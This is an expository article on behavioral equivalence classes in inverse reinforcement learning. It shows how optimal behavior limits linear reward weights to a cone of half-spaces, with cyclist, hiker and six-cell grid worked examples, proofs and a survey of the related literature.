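# Behavioral equivalence classes of reward weights as intersections of half-spaces

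## Background: rewards, optimal policies and half-spaces

A behavioral equivalence class is the set of all reward functions under which a given way of acting is the best available. The notion belongs to inverse reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning that infers an agent's reward function from its behavior. Usually, more than one reward function is consistent with the same behavior. When the reward is a weighted sum of known features and the problem has finitely many states and actions, the class is a cone with flat sides, defined by a finite list of linear inequalities on the weights.

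### Decisions, values and weighted rewards

The usual model of a sequential decision is the Markov decision process. It has a set of states, a set of actions, and a transition function that gives the probability of each possible next state for every state and action. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. A reward function R assigns a number to each state. A discount factor γ, at least 0 and less than 1, multiplies a reward t steps away by γ^t, so with γ = 0.9 a reward ten steps away is worth about 35 percent of the same reward now.

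A policy, written π, is a complete rule for acting. It names an action for every state, or a probability for each action. The state value of a policy is the total discounted reward that an agent can expect from a state onwards:

V^π(s) = E[R(s₀) + γR(s₁) + γ²R(s₂) + …], starting at s₀ = s and following π.

The action value, or Q-value, is the expected return from taking action a first and following π from then on.

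Q^π(s, a) = R(s) + γ E[V^π(s′)], where s′ is the state that a leads to.

A policy is optimal if no other policy has a higher value from any state. In each state, an optimal policy therefore takes only actions with the highest Q-value.

Writing down R by hand is often the hard part. Abbeel and Ng, in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give driving as an example: most people can drive, but few could state exactly how a driver should trade one aim off against another. Their remedy, which much of the later literature shares, is to suppose that the reward is a weighted sum of known features:

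R(s) = w·φ(s) = w₁φ₁(s) + … + w_kφ_k(s).

Here φ(s) is a list of k numbers describing the state, and w is a list of k weights expressing how much each number matters. The reward must be linear in w, but the features can be nonlinear functions of the state, as Brown and Niekum (2019) point out in *Machine Teaching for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*.

Suppose a cyclist is riding to the office. Each block of road is a state, and a block is either quiet, with φ = (1, 0), or busy, with φ = (0, 1). The cyclist dislikes a busy block three times as much as a quiet one, so w = (−1, −3). Arriving ends the trip and adds no reward. The trips are short, so we ignore discounting. From home, the cyclist can ride four quiet blocks, worth −4, or two busy ones, worth −6, and takes the quiet route. From the gym, the options are ten quiet blocks, worth −10, or two busy ones, worth −6, and the cyclist takes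 the busy route.

### Why behavior leaves the reward open

Inverse reinforcement learning reverses the problem. An onlooker who knows the map and sees the cyclist's choices tries to infer what the weights could be.

Not the weights themselves. If the true weights were (−2, −6), every route would be worth exactly twice as much below zero, and the comparison between any two routes would come out as before. The same goes for every other positive factor. Choices depend on which value is larger, and multiplying all the values by one positive number never changes that. (A negative factor would turn every preference around.)

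Multiplying the weights by a positive constant doesn't change which behavior is optimal, but changing their ratio can. A cyclist who minds busy blocks four times as much as quiet ones, with w = (−1, −4), would also take the quiet way from home (−4 against −8) and the busy way from the gym (−8 against −10), so the onlooker can't yet tell the two cyclists apart. They would choose differently from the station, where the options are seven quiet blocks or two busy ones. The first cyclist would take the busy route (−6 against −7), and the second would take the quiet one (−7 against −8).

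Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, treat the fact that many rewards fit the same policy as the central difficulty in generalizing behavior to new environments. More data would not remove this ambiguity, because it remains even when the observer knows the policy exactly. It also remains under two common alternatives to assuming a perfectly optimal agent, one in which the agent also values some randomness in its behavior and one in which it picks better actions with higher probability but not with certainty. The behavioral equivalence class belongs to the simplest model, in which the agent acts optimally.

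Sometimes the ambiguity does not matter. Abbeel and Ng proved that their algorithm finds a policy that performs close to the expert's under the expert's unknown reward, even though the algorithm may never recover that reward. If the cyclist's onlooker only ever needs to ride from home or from the gym, copying the cyclist is enough. The full set of possible rewards matters when someone has to act where the expert gave no example, or has to judge a reward that came from somewhere else.

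### Half-spaces and cones

The cyclist's choice from home puts one condition on the weights. Four quiet blocks must be worth at least as much as two busy ones: 4w₁ ≥ 2w₂, or, with everything on one side, (4, −2)·w ≥ 0. (How an optimal action yields such an inequality in a general Markov decision process takes a little more work, because of discounting and chance.)

The inequality a·w ≥ 0, where a is a fixed nonzero vector, describes a half-space, which is all the points on or to one side of a flat boundary through the origin. With two weights, the space is a plane, the boundary is a straight line, and the half-space is half of the plane. The vector a, called the normal of the half-space, is perpendicular to the boundary and points into the half-space.

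We can plot the weight for quiet blocks, w₁, on the horizontal axis and the weight for busy blocks, w₂, on the vertical axis. The choice from home requires the weights to lie on or below the line of slope 2 through the origin. The choice from the gym requires 2w₂ ≥ 10w₁, so the weights must also lie on or above the line of slope 5 through the origin. The weights that meet both conditions are the intersection of the two half-planes, a wedge in the lower left quadrant with its point at the origin and its edges passing through (−1, −2) and (−1, −5). The true weights (−1, −3) are inside the wedge, and so are (−1, −4).

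In this wedge, a busy block is penalized between two and five times as heavily as a quiet one. The two choices together also imply that both weights are negative, except at the origin, where both are zero. Neither choice is enough to show this alone. After only the trip from home, an onlooker could still believe that the cyclist enjoys quiet streets for their own sake, with w₁ above zero, and after only the trip from the gym, that the cyclist might enjoy traffic.

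The intersection of finitely many half-spaces whose boundaries all pass through the origin is a polyhedral cone. It is called a cone because if it contains a weight vector, it also contains every positive multiple of that vector. This is the geometric form of the scaling ambiguity. The cone is also convex, so it contains every weighted average of any two vectors in it. Correspondingly, a policy that is optimal under two rewards is optimal under any weighted average of them. With three weights, the wedge becomes something like an infinitely long pyramid standing on its tip. With more weights, it can't be drawn, but the inequalities work the same way.

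### The class and its names

The behavioral equivalence class (BEC) of a policy π is the set of weight vectors under which π is optimal:

BEC(π) = {w : π is optimal for the reward R(s) = w·φ(s)}.

If the cyclist has a real choice only on the trips from home and from the gym, the wedge is exactly the equivalence class of the cyclist's policy.

This set was studied before it had this name. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, characterized all the reward functions for which a given policy is optimal, and showed that linear inequalities describe them. They saw the size of the set as a problem, which they called "degeneracy" in the abstract. As a rule of thumb for choosing one reward, they proposed preferring a reward that separates the observed policy as sharply as possible from the others. Zhang and Parkes (2008), in *Value-Based Policy Teaching with Active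 Indirect Elicitation*, called the set the agent's IRL space and denoted it IRL^π. They also connected it to the theory of revealed preference in economics, which infers what consumers want from what they buy.

Cakmak and Lopes applied this geometry to teaching in *Algorithmic and Human Teaching of Sequential Decision Tasks* (2012). They described the constraints from a set of demonstrations as half-spaces whose boundaries pass through the origin and whose intersection contains the true weights. Brown and Niekum used the same construction in 2019, calling it a "behavioral equivalence class". They credited the mathematics to Ng and Russell and noted that Zhang, Parkes and Chen had already used such classes of rewards in 2009.

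Later papers use other names. *Value Alignment Verification* (Brown, Schneider and colleagues, 2021) uses "consistent reward set". Two papers on teaching people how a robot behaves, *Reasoning about Counterfactuals to Improve Human Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) and *Closed-loop Teaching via Demonstrations to Improve Policy Transparency* (2024), use "behavior equivalence class" for the rewards that fit a single demonstration, usually a larger set than the rewards that fit the whole policy. Lazzati and Metelli use "feasible set", and *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) uses "feasible reward set".

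These names don't always refer to exactly the same set. Brown and Niekum require the policy to be optimal in every state, including states that the agent never visits. Lazzati and Metelli require it only in states that the expert can reach from the starting state, so behavior in unreachable states doesn't constrain the reward. They also let the reward for each state-action pair vary freely, instead of computing it from features. Kim and colleagues also start from a cone, but keep only the part where the rewards are nonnegative and add up to one, which removes the scaling ambiguity and makes the set bounded.

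"Equivalence class" is a slight misnomer, because equivalence classes in mathematics never overlap, whereas one weight vector can lie in the behavioral equivalence classes of several policies. Any reward under which two policies are both optimal lies in the classes of both, and the zero reward lies in the class of every policy. *Class Teaching for Inverse Reinforcement Learners* (2019) uses a true equivalence relation, in which two rewards are "policy equivalent" if they have the same optimal policy. In *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Amin, Jiang and Singh (2017) use "behavioral equivalence" for a much stricter relation, in which two rewards must lead to the same optimal policies in every possible environment, whatever task reward is added to both. They prove that only rewards that differ by the same constant in every state are equivalent in this sense. Scaling a reward does not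 preserve this equivalence, because adding a known task reward reveals the scale of the hidden one.

### Who needs the set

A teacher can use the cone to choose which examples to show. A demonstration is informative if it rules out much of what the learner still considers possible, and the best place to start one is often where the alternatives are almost equally good. The cyclist's station is such a place. A learner that sees the cyclist ride through traffic from there can conclude that a busy block is at most three and a half times as bad as a quiet one, down from a limit of five times. Cakmak and Lopes chose demonstrations this way for four navigation tasks. A learner that saw randomly chosen demonstrations of the same optimal policies needed about sixteen times as many to do equally well in two of the tasks, and about eight times as many in the other two.

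Cakmak and Lopes measured progress by the volume of possible reward weights that remained. Brown and Niekum instead looked for a small set of demonstrations whose inequalities reproduce the policy's whole cone. On 20 random grids with eight features, their learner chose a wrong action in fewer than 1 percent of states. With the volume method, the learner chose wrong actions in almost 19 percent of states even at the most careful setting, partly because the method stopped after too few demonstrations. When the learner is a person, each inequality can serve as a small lesson. *Closed-loop Teaching via Demonstrations to Improve Policy Transparency* treats a constraint as a "knowledge component", such as a trade-off between two features.

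A learner can use the same set to track which rewards are still possible. Zhang and Parkes consider someone who wants to influence an agent but can only offer incentives, not give orders, such as a parent who promises more television time to a child who comes home straight after school. The parent doesn't know how much the child values other activities. So the parent guesses a reward from the set that fits the child's behavior so far, offers the incentive that would work if the guess were right, and observes the response. If the response is not what the guess predicted, it adds inequalities that rule the guess out. In Zhang and Parkes's experiments, on problems with up to 20 states and 5 actions, the process settled after very few rounds.

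The third use is testing whether an agent's reward leads to behavior that is optimal by a human's standards. Brown and colleagues want a kind of "driver's test" for autonomous agents, with a short list of questions to establish this. If the agent can report its weights, the tester can check them against a fixed list of inequalities without working out how the agent would behave, and can reuse the list for other agents. The inequalities that define the human's consistent reward set do not quite suffice, because an agent with the zero reward would satisfy them but could behave in any way.

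All of these uses depend on what the observer knows beforehand. The observer must know the features. If the cyclist also cares about hills, and hills are not on the list, there may be no weights for quiet and busy blocks that describe the cyclist correctly. The observer must also know the transitions. Someone who wrongly believed that the quiet route from home had eight blocks would infer that the penalty for a busy block is at least four times the penalty for a quiet one, and would rule out the true weights. *Reasoning about Counterfactuals to Improve Human Inverse Reinforcement Learning* explicitly assumes that human learners know the entire decision process except for the weights.

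The most fragile assumption is probably that the demonstrator makes no mistakes. One mistaken turn into traffic on the way from home would reverse the first inequality, and the true ratio of three would fall outside the cone, no matter how many correct demonstrations followed. Kim and colleagues relax this assumption by setting a limit on how far each demonstrator's behavior may fall short of optimal.

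## How an optimal action becomes a linear constraint

The cyclist's inequalities came from counting blocks along two fixed routes. In most decision problems, an action may lead to any of several states, the agent keeps making choices afterwards, and later rewards count for less. The same method still works if we count expected, discounted blocks.

### From action values to half-spaces

Take a fixed policy π and ask how much of each feature it collects. The expected feature counts from a state s are

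μ(s) = E[φ(s₀) + γφ(s₁) + γ²φ(s₂) + …], starting at s₀ = s and following π.

μ(s) is a list of k numbers, one per feature. If a feature is 1 on busy blocks and 0 elsewhere, its entry in μ(s) is the number of busy blocks the agent can expect to ride from s onwards, where a block t steps away counts as γ^t of a block. These counts are also commonly called "successor features".

The counts for an agent that takes action a first and follows π from then on are

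μ(s, a) = φ(s) + γ E[μ(s′)], where s′ is the state that a leads to.

The reward in every state is w·φ(s), and w is the same everywhere, so we can take it out of the whole discounted sum. This gives V^π(s) = w·μ(s) and Q^π(s, a) = w·μ(s, a), which is also how Brown and colleagues write the action value. Action a is then at least as good as action b exactly when

w·(μ(s, a) − μ(s, b)) ≥ 0.

The difference in brackets is the constraint vector. It depends on the features, the transitions, the discount factor and π, but not on w, so the condition on w is linear. The weights that meet it form a half-space (or the whole space, if the two lists of counts are equal).

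In a small example with two decisions, a hiker at a trailhead can walk to a lake or climb to a hut. From the hut, the hiker can go on to a summit or a waterfall. After any of these three sights, the hiker goes home, which ends the trip. Each sight has its own feature, the other places have none, and γ = 0.9. The policy is to walk from the trailhead to the lake and, if ever at the hut, to go on to the summit.

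With the features ordered as lake, summit, waterfall, the counts for walking to the lake are (0.9, 0, 0), because the hiker arrives one step later. The counts for climbing to the hut are (0, 0.81, 0), because the policy then leads to the summit, two steps from the trailhead. Subtracting the second from the first gives the constraint vector (0.9, −0.81, 0), so w_lake ≥ 0.9 w_summit. At the hut, the counts are (0, 0.9, 0) for the summit and (0, 0, 0.9) for the waterfall, so w_summit ≥ w_waterfall. Random transitions would change only the numbers in these constraints. For example, if bad weather sent the hiker home from the hut half the time, the 0.81 would become 0.405.

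### Why single deviations are enough

These two inequalities describe the policy's whole behavioral equivalence class. In general, a policy π that names one action per state is optimal under w if and only if

w·(μ(s, π(s)) − μ(s, b)) ≥ 0 for every state s and every action b.

These inequalities may seem insufficient because each covers only an agent that departs from π once and then immediately returns to it. Another policy can differ from π in every state, and it seems possible that two changes could each be harmful alone but beneficial together.

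They can't, and the proof shows why. Define the advantage of an action as A(s, b) = Q^π(s, b) − V^π(s), the gain from taking b once in s and then returning to π. The inequalities hold exactly when no advantage is positive, and this is how *Inverse Concave-Utility Reinforcement Learning is Inverse Game Theory* (2024) defines the set of consistent rewards. Now let an agent follow some other policy π′ from a state s₀. On average, the advantage of its action at step t is R(s_t) + γV^π(s_{t+1}) − V^π(s_t). Weight each of these terms by γ^t and add them up:

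[R(s₀) + γV^π(s₁) − V^π(s₀)] + γ[R(s₁) + γV^π(s₂) − V^π(s₁)] + …

Every value after V^π(s₀) appears twice, once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, and cancels. (If we stop after T steps, a term γ^T V^π(s_T) is left over, but it shrinks to zero as T grows.) What remains is the discounted reward that π′ collects, minus V^π(s₀). Taking expectations,

V^π′(s₀) − V^π(s₀) = E[A(s₀, a₀) + γA(s₁, a₁) + γ²A(s₂, a₂) + …], following π′.

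The total gain from switching from π to π′ is a discounted sum of one-step gains. If all the inequalities hold, every term in this sum is zero or negative, so π′ is no better than π from any state. Since π′ could be any policy, π is optimal.

For the other direction, suppose one inequality fails, so that A(s, b) > 0 for some state s and action b. Let π′ take b in s and match π everywhere else. Each term in the sum is either A(s, b) or zero, and if the agent starts in s, the first term is positive. So π′ does better than π from s, and π is not optimal.

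The proof in Brown and Niekum's appendix shows only that optimality implies the inequalities. For the converse, Lazzati and Metelli rely on the policy improvement theorem, a standard result that also follows from the sum above.

In the hiker's case, no inequality directly compares the lake with the waterfall, but the two inequalities together give w_lake ≥ 0.9 w_summit ≥ 0.9 w_waterfall. Climbing to the hut and then going to the waterfall is therefore no better than going to the lake. If climbing were better only because of the waterfall, the waterfall would have to be worth more than the summit, which would violate the inequality at the hut.

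Checking a policy against single deviations takes far fewer inequalities than comparing it with every other deterministic policy. With |S| states and |A| actions, there are |S|(|A| − 1) inequalities, since comparing π(s) with itself gives only 0 ≥ 0. A nine-by-nine grid with four actions in every cell has 81 × 3 = 243 single deviations, but 4^81 deterministic policies, a number with 49 digits. If an optimal policy sometimes takes one action and sometimes another in the same state, both must have the highest value, so the constraints also include an equation setting their values equal.

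### Computing the counts

The definition of μ(s) is an infinite sum, but nobody has to add it up. The counts from s are the features of s plus the discounted average of the counts from the next state:

μ(s) = φ(s) + γ Σ_{s′} P(s′ | s, π(s)) μ(s′).

There is one such equation for every state, and together they form a system of linear equations. To write it compactly, let Φ be the table whose rows are the feature lists φ(s), M the table whose rows are the unknown counts μ(s), and P_π the matrix of transition probabilities from each state to each other state under π. Then

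M = Φ + γP_π M, and so M = (I − γP_π)⁻¹Φ,

where I is the identity matrix. The inverse always exists because γ is less than 1. Its entry in row s and column s′ is the expected discounted number of visits to s′ by an agent that starts in s, so multiplying by Φ turns visits to states into amounts of features.

Solving this system once gives the counts under π for all states and all features. For each action a, one further step gives the table M_a of the counts μ(s, a):

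M_a = Φ + γP_a M,

where P_a holds the transition probabilities when the agent takes a in every state. The rows of M − M_a are the constraint vectors for action a.

None of this requires finding an optimal policy, which Brown and Niekum note takes more computation. In their experiment with random 81-cell grids, the complete method, including finding an optimal policy and choosing demonstrations, took just under one second on average.

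*Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* gave the same theorem in matrix form. A policy π is optimal if and only if, for every action a,

(P_π − P_a)(I − γP_π)⁻¹Φw ≥ 0,

with one inequality per row. (Ng and Russell's basic version has a separate reward for each state, so it has a reward vector R in place of Φw.) To see that this is the same condition, subtract M_a = Φ + γP_a M from M = Φ + γP_π M. The Φ terms cancel, which leaves

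M − M_a = γ(P_π − P_a)M = γ(P_π − P_a)(I − γP_π)⁻¹Φ.

The matrix form therefore differs from the table of constraint vectors only by the positive factor γ, which doesn't change the direction of an inequality. Komanduru and Honorio (2019), in *On the Correctness and Sample Complexity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, list the rows separately, one vector for each state and each action the policy doesn't choose. Brown and Niekum use the matrix form to compute the constraints of a six-cell grid.

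Φ cancels because, when the reward depends only on the state, the agent receives the current state's reward whatever it does next. The term R(s) therefore drops out of the comparison between actions, and the chosen action must lead to states whose average value is at least as high as for any other action. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a set of lecture slides by Oh, derives Ng and Russell's condition this way. Two actions with the same probabilities of reaching each next state have equal value under every state-only reward. If γ is zero, all actions in a state have equal value, so every policy is optimal under every such reward. The matrix form is wrong in that case because its derivation divides by γ.

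### Rewards on actions, continuous states and unknown transitions

Sometimes the reward depends on the action as well as the state, so that R(s, a) = w·φ(s, a). A cyclist might dislike turning left, whatever the street. The proof goes through as before, but the current features no longer cancel, and the constraint vector becomes

φ(s, π(s)) − φ(s, b) + γ(E[μ(s′) | π(s)] − E[μ(s′) | b]).

Lazzati and Metelli work through a problem with two states and two actions. In the first state, action 1 stays put and action 2 moves to the second state, which neither action can leave. The policy takes action 1 everywhere. Writing r_ij for the reward of action j in state i, the two conditions are

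r₁₁ ≥ (1 − γ)r₁₂ + γr₂₁ and r₂₁ ≥ r₂₂.

The second one compares two actions with identical consequences, so it concerns only their immediate rewards. With a state-only reward it would vanish.

When every state-action pair can have its own reward, there is also a recipe for producing the members of the class directly. Choose any number V(s) for each state and a number A(s, a) for each action, equal to zero if the policy takes the action and at most zero otherwise. The reward

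r(s, a) = V(s) − γ Σ_{s′} P(s′ | s, a)V(s′) + A(s, a)

then makes the policy optimal, with V as its value function and A as its advantages, and every reward in the class has this form. *Active Exploration for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) calls the inequalities the implicit description of the set and a formula of this kind the explicit one, and gives both for problems with a fixed number of steps. If the reward has to be a weighted sum of features, the recipe is less useful, because most of the rewards it produces will not be expressible with the features available.

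A continuous state space has infinitely many states, so it is impossible to list an inequality for each one. Brown and Niekum suggest sampling a representative set of starting states and running the optimal policy from them. If the counts are accurate, leaving out inequalities can enlarge the set but not shrink it. Weights that violate a sampled inequality are therefore outside the class, but weights that satisfy all of them may still violate an inequality from an unsampled state.

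There is also no finite table M to solve for. We can instead estimate μ(s, b) by simulating many runs that start in s, take b, and then follow π, and averaging their discounted feature sums. The runs can be short. With γ = 0.9 and features between 0 and 1, all steps after the first hundred together add less than 0.0003 to any entry. Brown and Niekum also point to methods that learn successor features from experience in continuous spaces, without a model of the transitions.

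Unknown transitions cause more trouble in principle, because errors in the probabilities carry over into the constraint vectors. Komanduru and Honorio show that if no estimated transition probability is off by more than ε, no entry of a constraint vector is off by more than 2ε((n − 1)γ + 1)/(1 − γ)², where n is the number of states and each state has its own reward. With six states and γ = 0.9, this bound is 1,100ε. Typical errors should be much smaller than this worst case, but the bound shows how a long horizon can magnify small estimation errors.

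Whether the mistake matters depends on the margin by which a reward can satisfy the inequalities. Suppose some reward vector, scaled so that the absolute values of its entries sum to one, satisfies every true inequality by at least β. Komanduru and Honorio prove that if every entry of the estimated constraint vectors is within β/2 of its true value, the reward their algorithm finds makes the policy optimal under the true transitions. The number of observations that guarantees this grows in proportion to 1/β², so halving the margin means collecting four times as much data, and no finite amount is enough when the margin is zero.

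More data of the same kind doesn't always help either. Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli (2024), in *Offline Inverse RL*, study a learner that has a fixed set of recordings and can't try actions itself. If no recording shows what happens after some action, the learner can't compute that action's counts. They therefore aim for two sets that the data can determine, the largest one inside the true set and the smallest one containing it.

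### Counts from the wrong policy

The constraint vectors for π must use π's own counts. Code that tests many policies can easily get this wrong by computing one table of counts and using it for every policy.

The hiker's policy goes to the lake from the trailhead and to the summit from the hut. Suppose someone tests it with counts from a different policy that goes to the waterfall from the hut. The inequality at the trailhead becomes w_lake ≥ 0.9 w_waterfall, and the one at the hut stays the same. The weights (1, 2, 0) satisfy both inequalities. But under these weights, going to the lake from the trailhead is worth 0.9 and climbing to the summit is worth 0.81 × 2 = 1.62, so the hiker's policy is not optimal.

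The mistake can also exclude weights that belong in the class. The policy of climbing to the hut and going on to the summit is optimal under (1, 2, 0). But with counts from the waterfall policy, climbing to the hut appears to be worth nothing, so the test rejects these weights.

Part of the confusion comes from two different descriptions of the counts. Brown and Niekum's main text defines them by following π after the first action, while their appendix describes the agent as "acting optimally thereafter". The two descriptions give the same values for a teacher's optimal policy and the teacher's own weights, but they can differ when the weights vary. If the hiker always chose the better sight from the hut, climbing there would be worth 0.81 times the larger of w_summit and w_waterfall, which is not a linear function of the weights. Fixing the policy followed after the first action keeps the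 values linear in the weights, so each constraint is a single half-space. Brown and colleagues avoid the ambiguity by stating the set in terms of Q^π, the action values of the policy under test.

### Optimal everywhere or only from the start

The theorem requires π to be optimal from every state. A hiker who always starts at the trailhead and walks to the lake never reaches the hut, so one could reasonably require only that π be optimal from the trailhead.

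That is a weaker condition, and it gives a larger set of weights. From the trailhead, walking to the lake is optimal if it is at least as good as climbing to the hut and choosing either sight:

w_lake ≥ 0.9 w_summit and w_lake ≥ 0.9 w_waterfall.

How the summit compares with the waterfall no longer matters. The weights (1, 0, 1) satisfy both conditions but fail the every-state test, because they make the waterfall the better choice at the hut.

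Lazzati and colleagues show that, for a deterministic expert in problems with a fixed number of steps, the every-state set always lies inside the start-state set, and the two are equal if the expert can reach every state at every step. *Randomized algorithms and PAC bounds for inverse reinforcement learning in continuous spaces* (2024) defines optimality from an initial distribution of states, so its set is a start-state set.

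For the start-state set, Lazzati and colleagues require the inequalities in the states that the expert reaches to hold for every policy that agrees with the expert there, whatever it does elsewhere. Deleting the inequalities of unreached states and keeping the rest is not enough. For the hiker, this would leave only w_lake ≥ 0.9 w_summit, since the counts for climbing to the hut assume that the hiker goes on to the summit. The weights (1, 0, 2) satisfy this inequality, although from the trailhead going to the waterfall is worth 1.62 and going to the lake only 0.9. The expert may do anything in an unreached state, but the best thing an agent could do there still limits the rewards.

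Checking every possible continuation would bring back the exponential number of policies. Kim and colleagues start from an even longer list, which compares the expert's occupancy measure, the discounted share of time that it spends on each state-action pair, with that of every possible policy. They then use linear programming duality to shorten it. Their version adds one unknown number v(s) for each state, which acts as an upper limit on what any policy can earn from there. The expert is optimal if such limits exist and the expert's return equals the limit at the start (averaged over starting states, if there are several). For the hiker, a single extra number v for the hut is enough:

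v ≥ 0.9 w_summit, v ≥ 0.9 w_waterfall, and w_lake ≥ v.

Which set to use depends on where the reward will be used. An agent that trains in the same environment with the same starting states needs only the start-state set because, as Lazzati and colleagues point out, it never reaches the states where it might act differently from the expert. If the hiker might start at the hut, the weights (1, 0, 1) will send the hiker from there to the waterfall, and only the every-state set rules out those weights. But the every-state set requires knowing what the expert would do at the hut, and recordings that all start at the trailhead and end at the lake don't contain this information.

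## Worked example: the constraints of a six-cell grid

Brown and Niekum illustrate a whole behavioral equivalence class with a grid small enough to work through by hand. The grid has two rows of three cells, numbered from left to right and top to bottom. Each entry below gives the cell's number, its color and the policy's move.

| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top row | 0, white, terminal | 1, grey, go left | 2, white, go down |
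| Bottom row | 3, white, go up | 4, white, go left | 5, white, go left |

The agent can try to move up, down, left or right from any cell, and moves are deterministic. A move off the grid leaves the agent in place but still counts as a time step. The run ends when the agent reaches cell 0. A white cell has features (1, 0) and the grey cell has features (0, 1), so the reward is w₀ on white cells and w₁ on the grey one. The discount factor is 0.9.

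The policy heads for cell 0 from every other cell. Its only odd-looking choice is at cell 2, where the agent takes the long way around the bottom row instead of the short path through the grey cell. It never enters the grey cell, and if it starts there, it leaves at once.

### The state counts

The counts are easiest to compute backwards from the end of the route. Cell 0 is white and the agent collects its feature once, so μ(0) = (1, 0). Cell 3 is also white and leads to cell 0, whose counts are discounted by 0.9 because they come one step later, so μ(3) = (1, 0) + 0.9 × (1, 0) = (1.9, 0). Cell 4 is white and leads to cell 3, so μ(4) = (1, 0) + 0.9 × (1.9, 0) = (2.71, 0). The same calculation gives the counts for the rest of the route.

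| Cell | Route under the policy | Expected feature counts μ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | (1, 0) |
| 1 | 1, 0 | (0.9, 1) |
| 2 | 2, 5, 4, 3, 0 | (4.0951, 0) |
| 3 | 3, 0 | (1.9, 0) |
| 4 | 4, 3, 0 | (2.71, 0) |
| 5 | 5, 4, 3, 0 | (3.439, 0) |

The matrix (I − γP_π)⁻¹ contains the same information cell by cell. Its row for cell 2 has the entries 1, 0.9, 0.81, 0.729 and 0.6561 for cells 2, 5, 4, 3 and 0, and a zero for cell 1. All five visited cells are white, and their entries add to 4.0951.

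### Fifteen constraint vectors

The agent has nothing to decide in cell 0. Each of the other five cells has three alternatives to the policy's move, which makes fifteen inequalities.

At cell 2, for example, the policy moves down to cell 5, and one alternative is to move left to cell 1. The features of cell 2 cancel, which leaves

0.9 × (μ(5) − μ(1)) = 0.9 × (3.439 − 0.9, 0 − 1) = (2.2851, −0.9).

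This vector points in the direction (2.539, −1). The other fourteen come from the same subtraction.

| Cell | Policy's move | Alternative | Constraint vector | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | left, to 0 | up, stays in 1 | (0.09, −0.9) | (0.1, −1) |
| 1 | left, to 0 | down, to 4 | (−1.539, 0) | (−1, 0) |
| 1 | left, to 0 | right, to 2 | (−2.78559, 0) | (−1, 0) |
| 2 | down, to 5 | left, to 1 | (2.2851, −0.9) | (2.539, −1) |
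| 2 | down, to 5 | up, stays in 2 | (−0.59049, 0) | (−1, 0) |
| 2 | down, to 5 | right, stays in 2 | (−0.59049, 0) | (−1, 0) |
| 3 | up, to 0 | left, stays in 3 | (−0.81, 0) | (−1, 0) |
| 3 | up, to 0 | down, stays in 3 | (−0.81, 0) | (−1, 0) |
| 3 | up, to 0 | right, to 4 | (−1.539, 0) | (−1, 0) |
| 4 | left, to 3 | up, to 1 | (0.9, −0.9) | (1, −1) |
| 4 | left, to 3 | down, stays in 4 | (−0.729, 0) | (−1, 0) |
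| 4 | left, to 3 | right, to 5 | (−1.3851, 0) | (−1, 0) |
| 5 | left, to 4 | up, to 2 | (−1.24659, 0) | (−1, 0) |
| 5 | left, to 4 | down, stays in 5 | (−0.6561, 0) | (−1, 0) |
| 5 | left, to 4 | right, stays in 5 | (−0.6561, 0) | (−1, 0) |

Twelve of the fifteen vectors point along (−1, 0), so there are only four different directions. The matrix form in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* gives the same vectors without the factor of 0.9.

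### What the inequalities say about behavior

The twelve vectors along (−1, 0) all give −w₀ ≥ 0, so white cells can't be rewarding. Each comes from comparing the policy with an alternative that reaches the end later and spends the extra time on white cells. If w₀ were 1, an agent in cell 3 would earn 1.9 by going straight up to cell 0, 2.71 by bumping into the left edge once first, and 10 by bumping into it forever, so it would never choose to go to cell 0.

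The lengths of these vectors measure the delay. From cell 3, one bump adds a white cell at the end of the route, two steps after the start, which gives a length of 0.9² = 0.81. Moving right from cell 3 adds two white cells, at steps two and three, which gives 0.81 + 0.729 = 1.539. The lengths don't affect the half-space, but they show how much return an agent with w₀ = −1 would lose from each mistake.

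At cell 4, the direction (1, −1) gives w₀ ≥ w₁. Two routes of equal length lead from there to the end, one through cell 3 (white) and one through cell 1 (grey), and they differ only in the color of that cell. An agent that chooses cell 3 therefore cannot prefer grey to white.

The direction (0.1, −1) comes from an agent in the grey cell that bumps into the top edge before it leaves. This earns the grey reward a second time and delays the final white cell by a step, which is a small benefit if the white reward is negative. In that case, the inequality w₁ ≤ 0.1w₀ means the grey reward must be low enough to outweigh the benefit of the delay. With the weights (−1, −0.05), leaving cell 1 at once is worth −0.95 and lingering for one step is worth −0.905, so the agent would linger.

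### The two routes out of cell 2

The remaining inequality, 2.539w₀ ≥ w₁, explains the detour. From cell 2, the agent can go around through cells 5, 4 and 3, or straight through the grey cell. The detour is at least as good if

w₀ + γw₀ + γ²w₀ + γ³w₀ + γ⁴w₀ ≥ w₀ + γw₁ + γ²w₀.

Both routes begin in cell 2, so the first term cancels. The γ² terms cancel as well, because two steps after the start the agent is on a white cell either way: cell 4 on the detour and cell 0 on the short route. Dividing what is left by γ gives

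(1 + γ² + γ³)w₀ ≥ w₁,

and 1 + 0.81 + 0.729 = 2.539. (Brown and Niekum's text calls the starting cell "state 3", but by their own numbering it is cell 2.)

Since w₀ can't be positive, this means the grey cell must be at least 2.539 times as bad as a white one. Without discounting, the factor would be 3, because the detour replaces one grey cell with three white ones. Discounting lowers it because two of those white cells come late in the route.

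Brown and Niekum's published answer for the class is the pair

−w₀ ≥ 0 and 2.539w₀ − w₁ ≥ 0.

The directions (1, −1) and (0.1, −1) are missing because the procedure uses linear programming to remove redundant constraints. Together, the two remaining inequalities, w₀ ≤ 0 and w₁ ≤ 2.539w₀, imply that the grey weight w₁ is also at most zero.

Later papers with Brown as an author also use this kind of grid. Brown and colleagues illustrate the consistent reward set with white and grey cells. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (Larian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) shows two such grids with different layouts, and two constraints again bound each set.

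### Checking two weight vectors

The weights (−1, −4) make the grey cell four times as bad as a white one, so they should lie in the class. The weights (−1, −2) make it only twice as bad, so they should lie outside it. Adding up the discounted rewards along the routes confirms both. The table lists each route that follows the policy just before its alternative.

| Route | Worth under (−1, −4) | Worth under (−1, −2) |
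|---|---|---|
| 2, 5, 4, 3, 0 (policy) | −4.0951 | −4.0951 |
| 2, 1, 0 | −5.41 | −3.61 |
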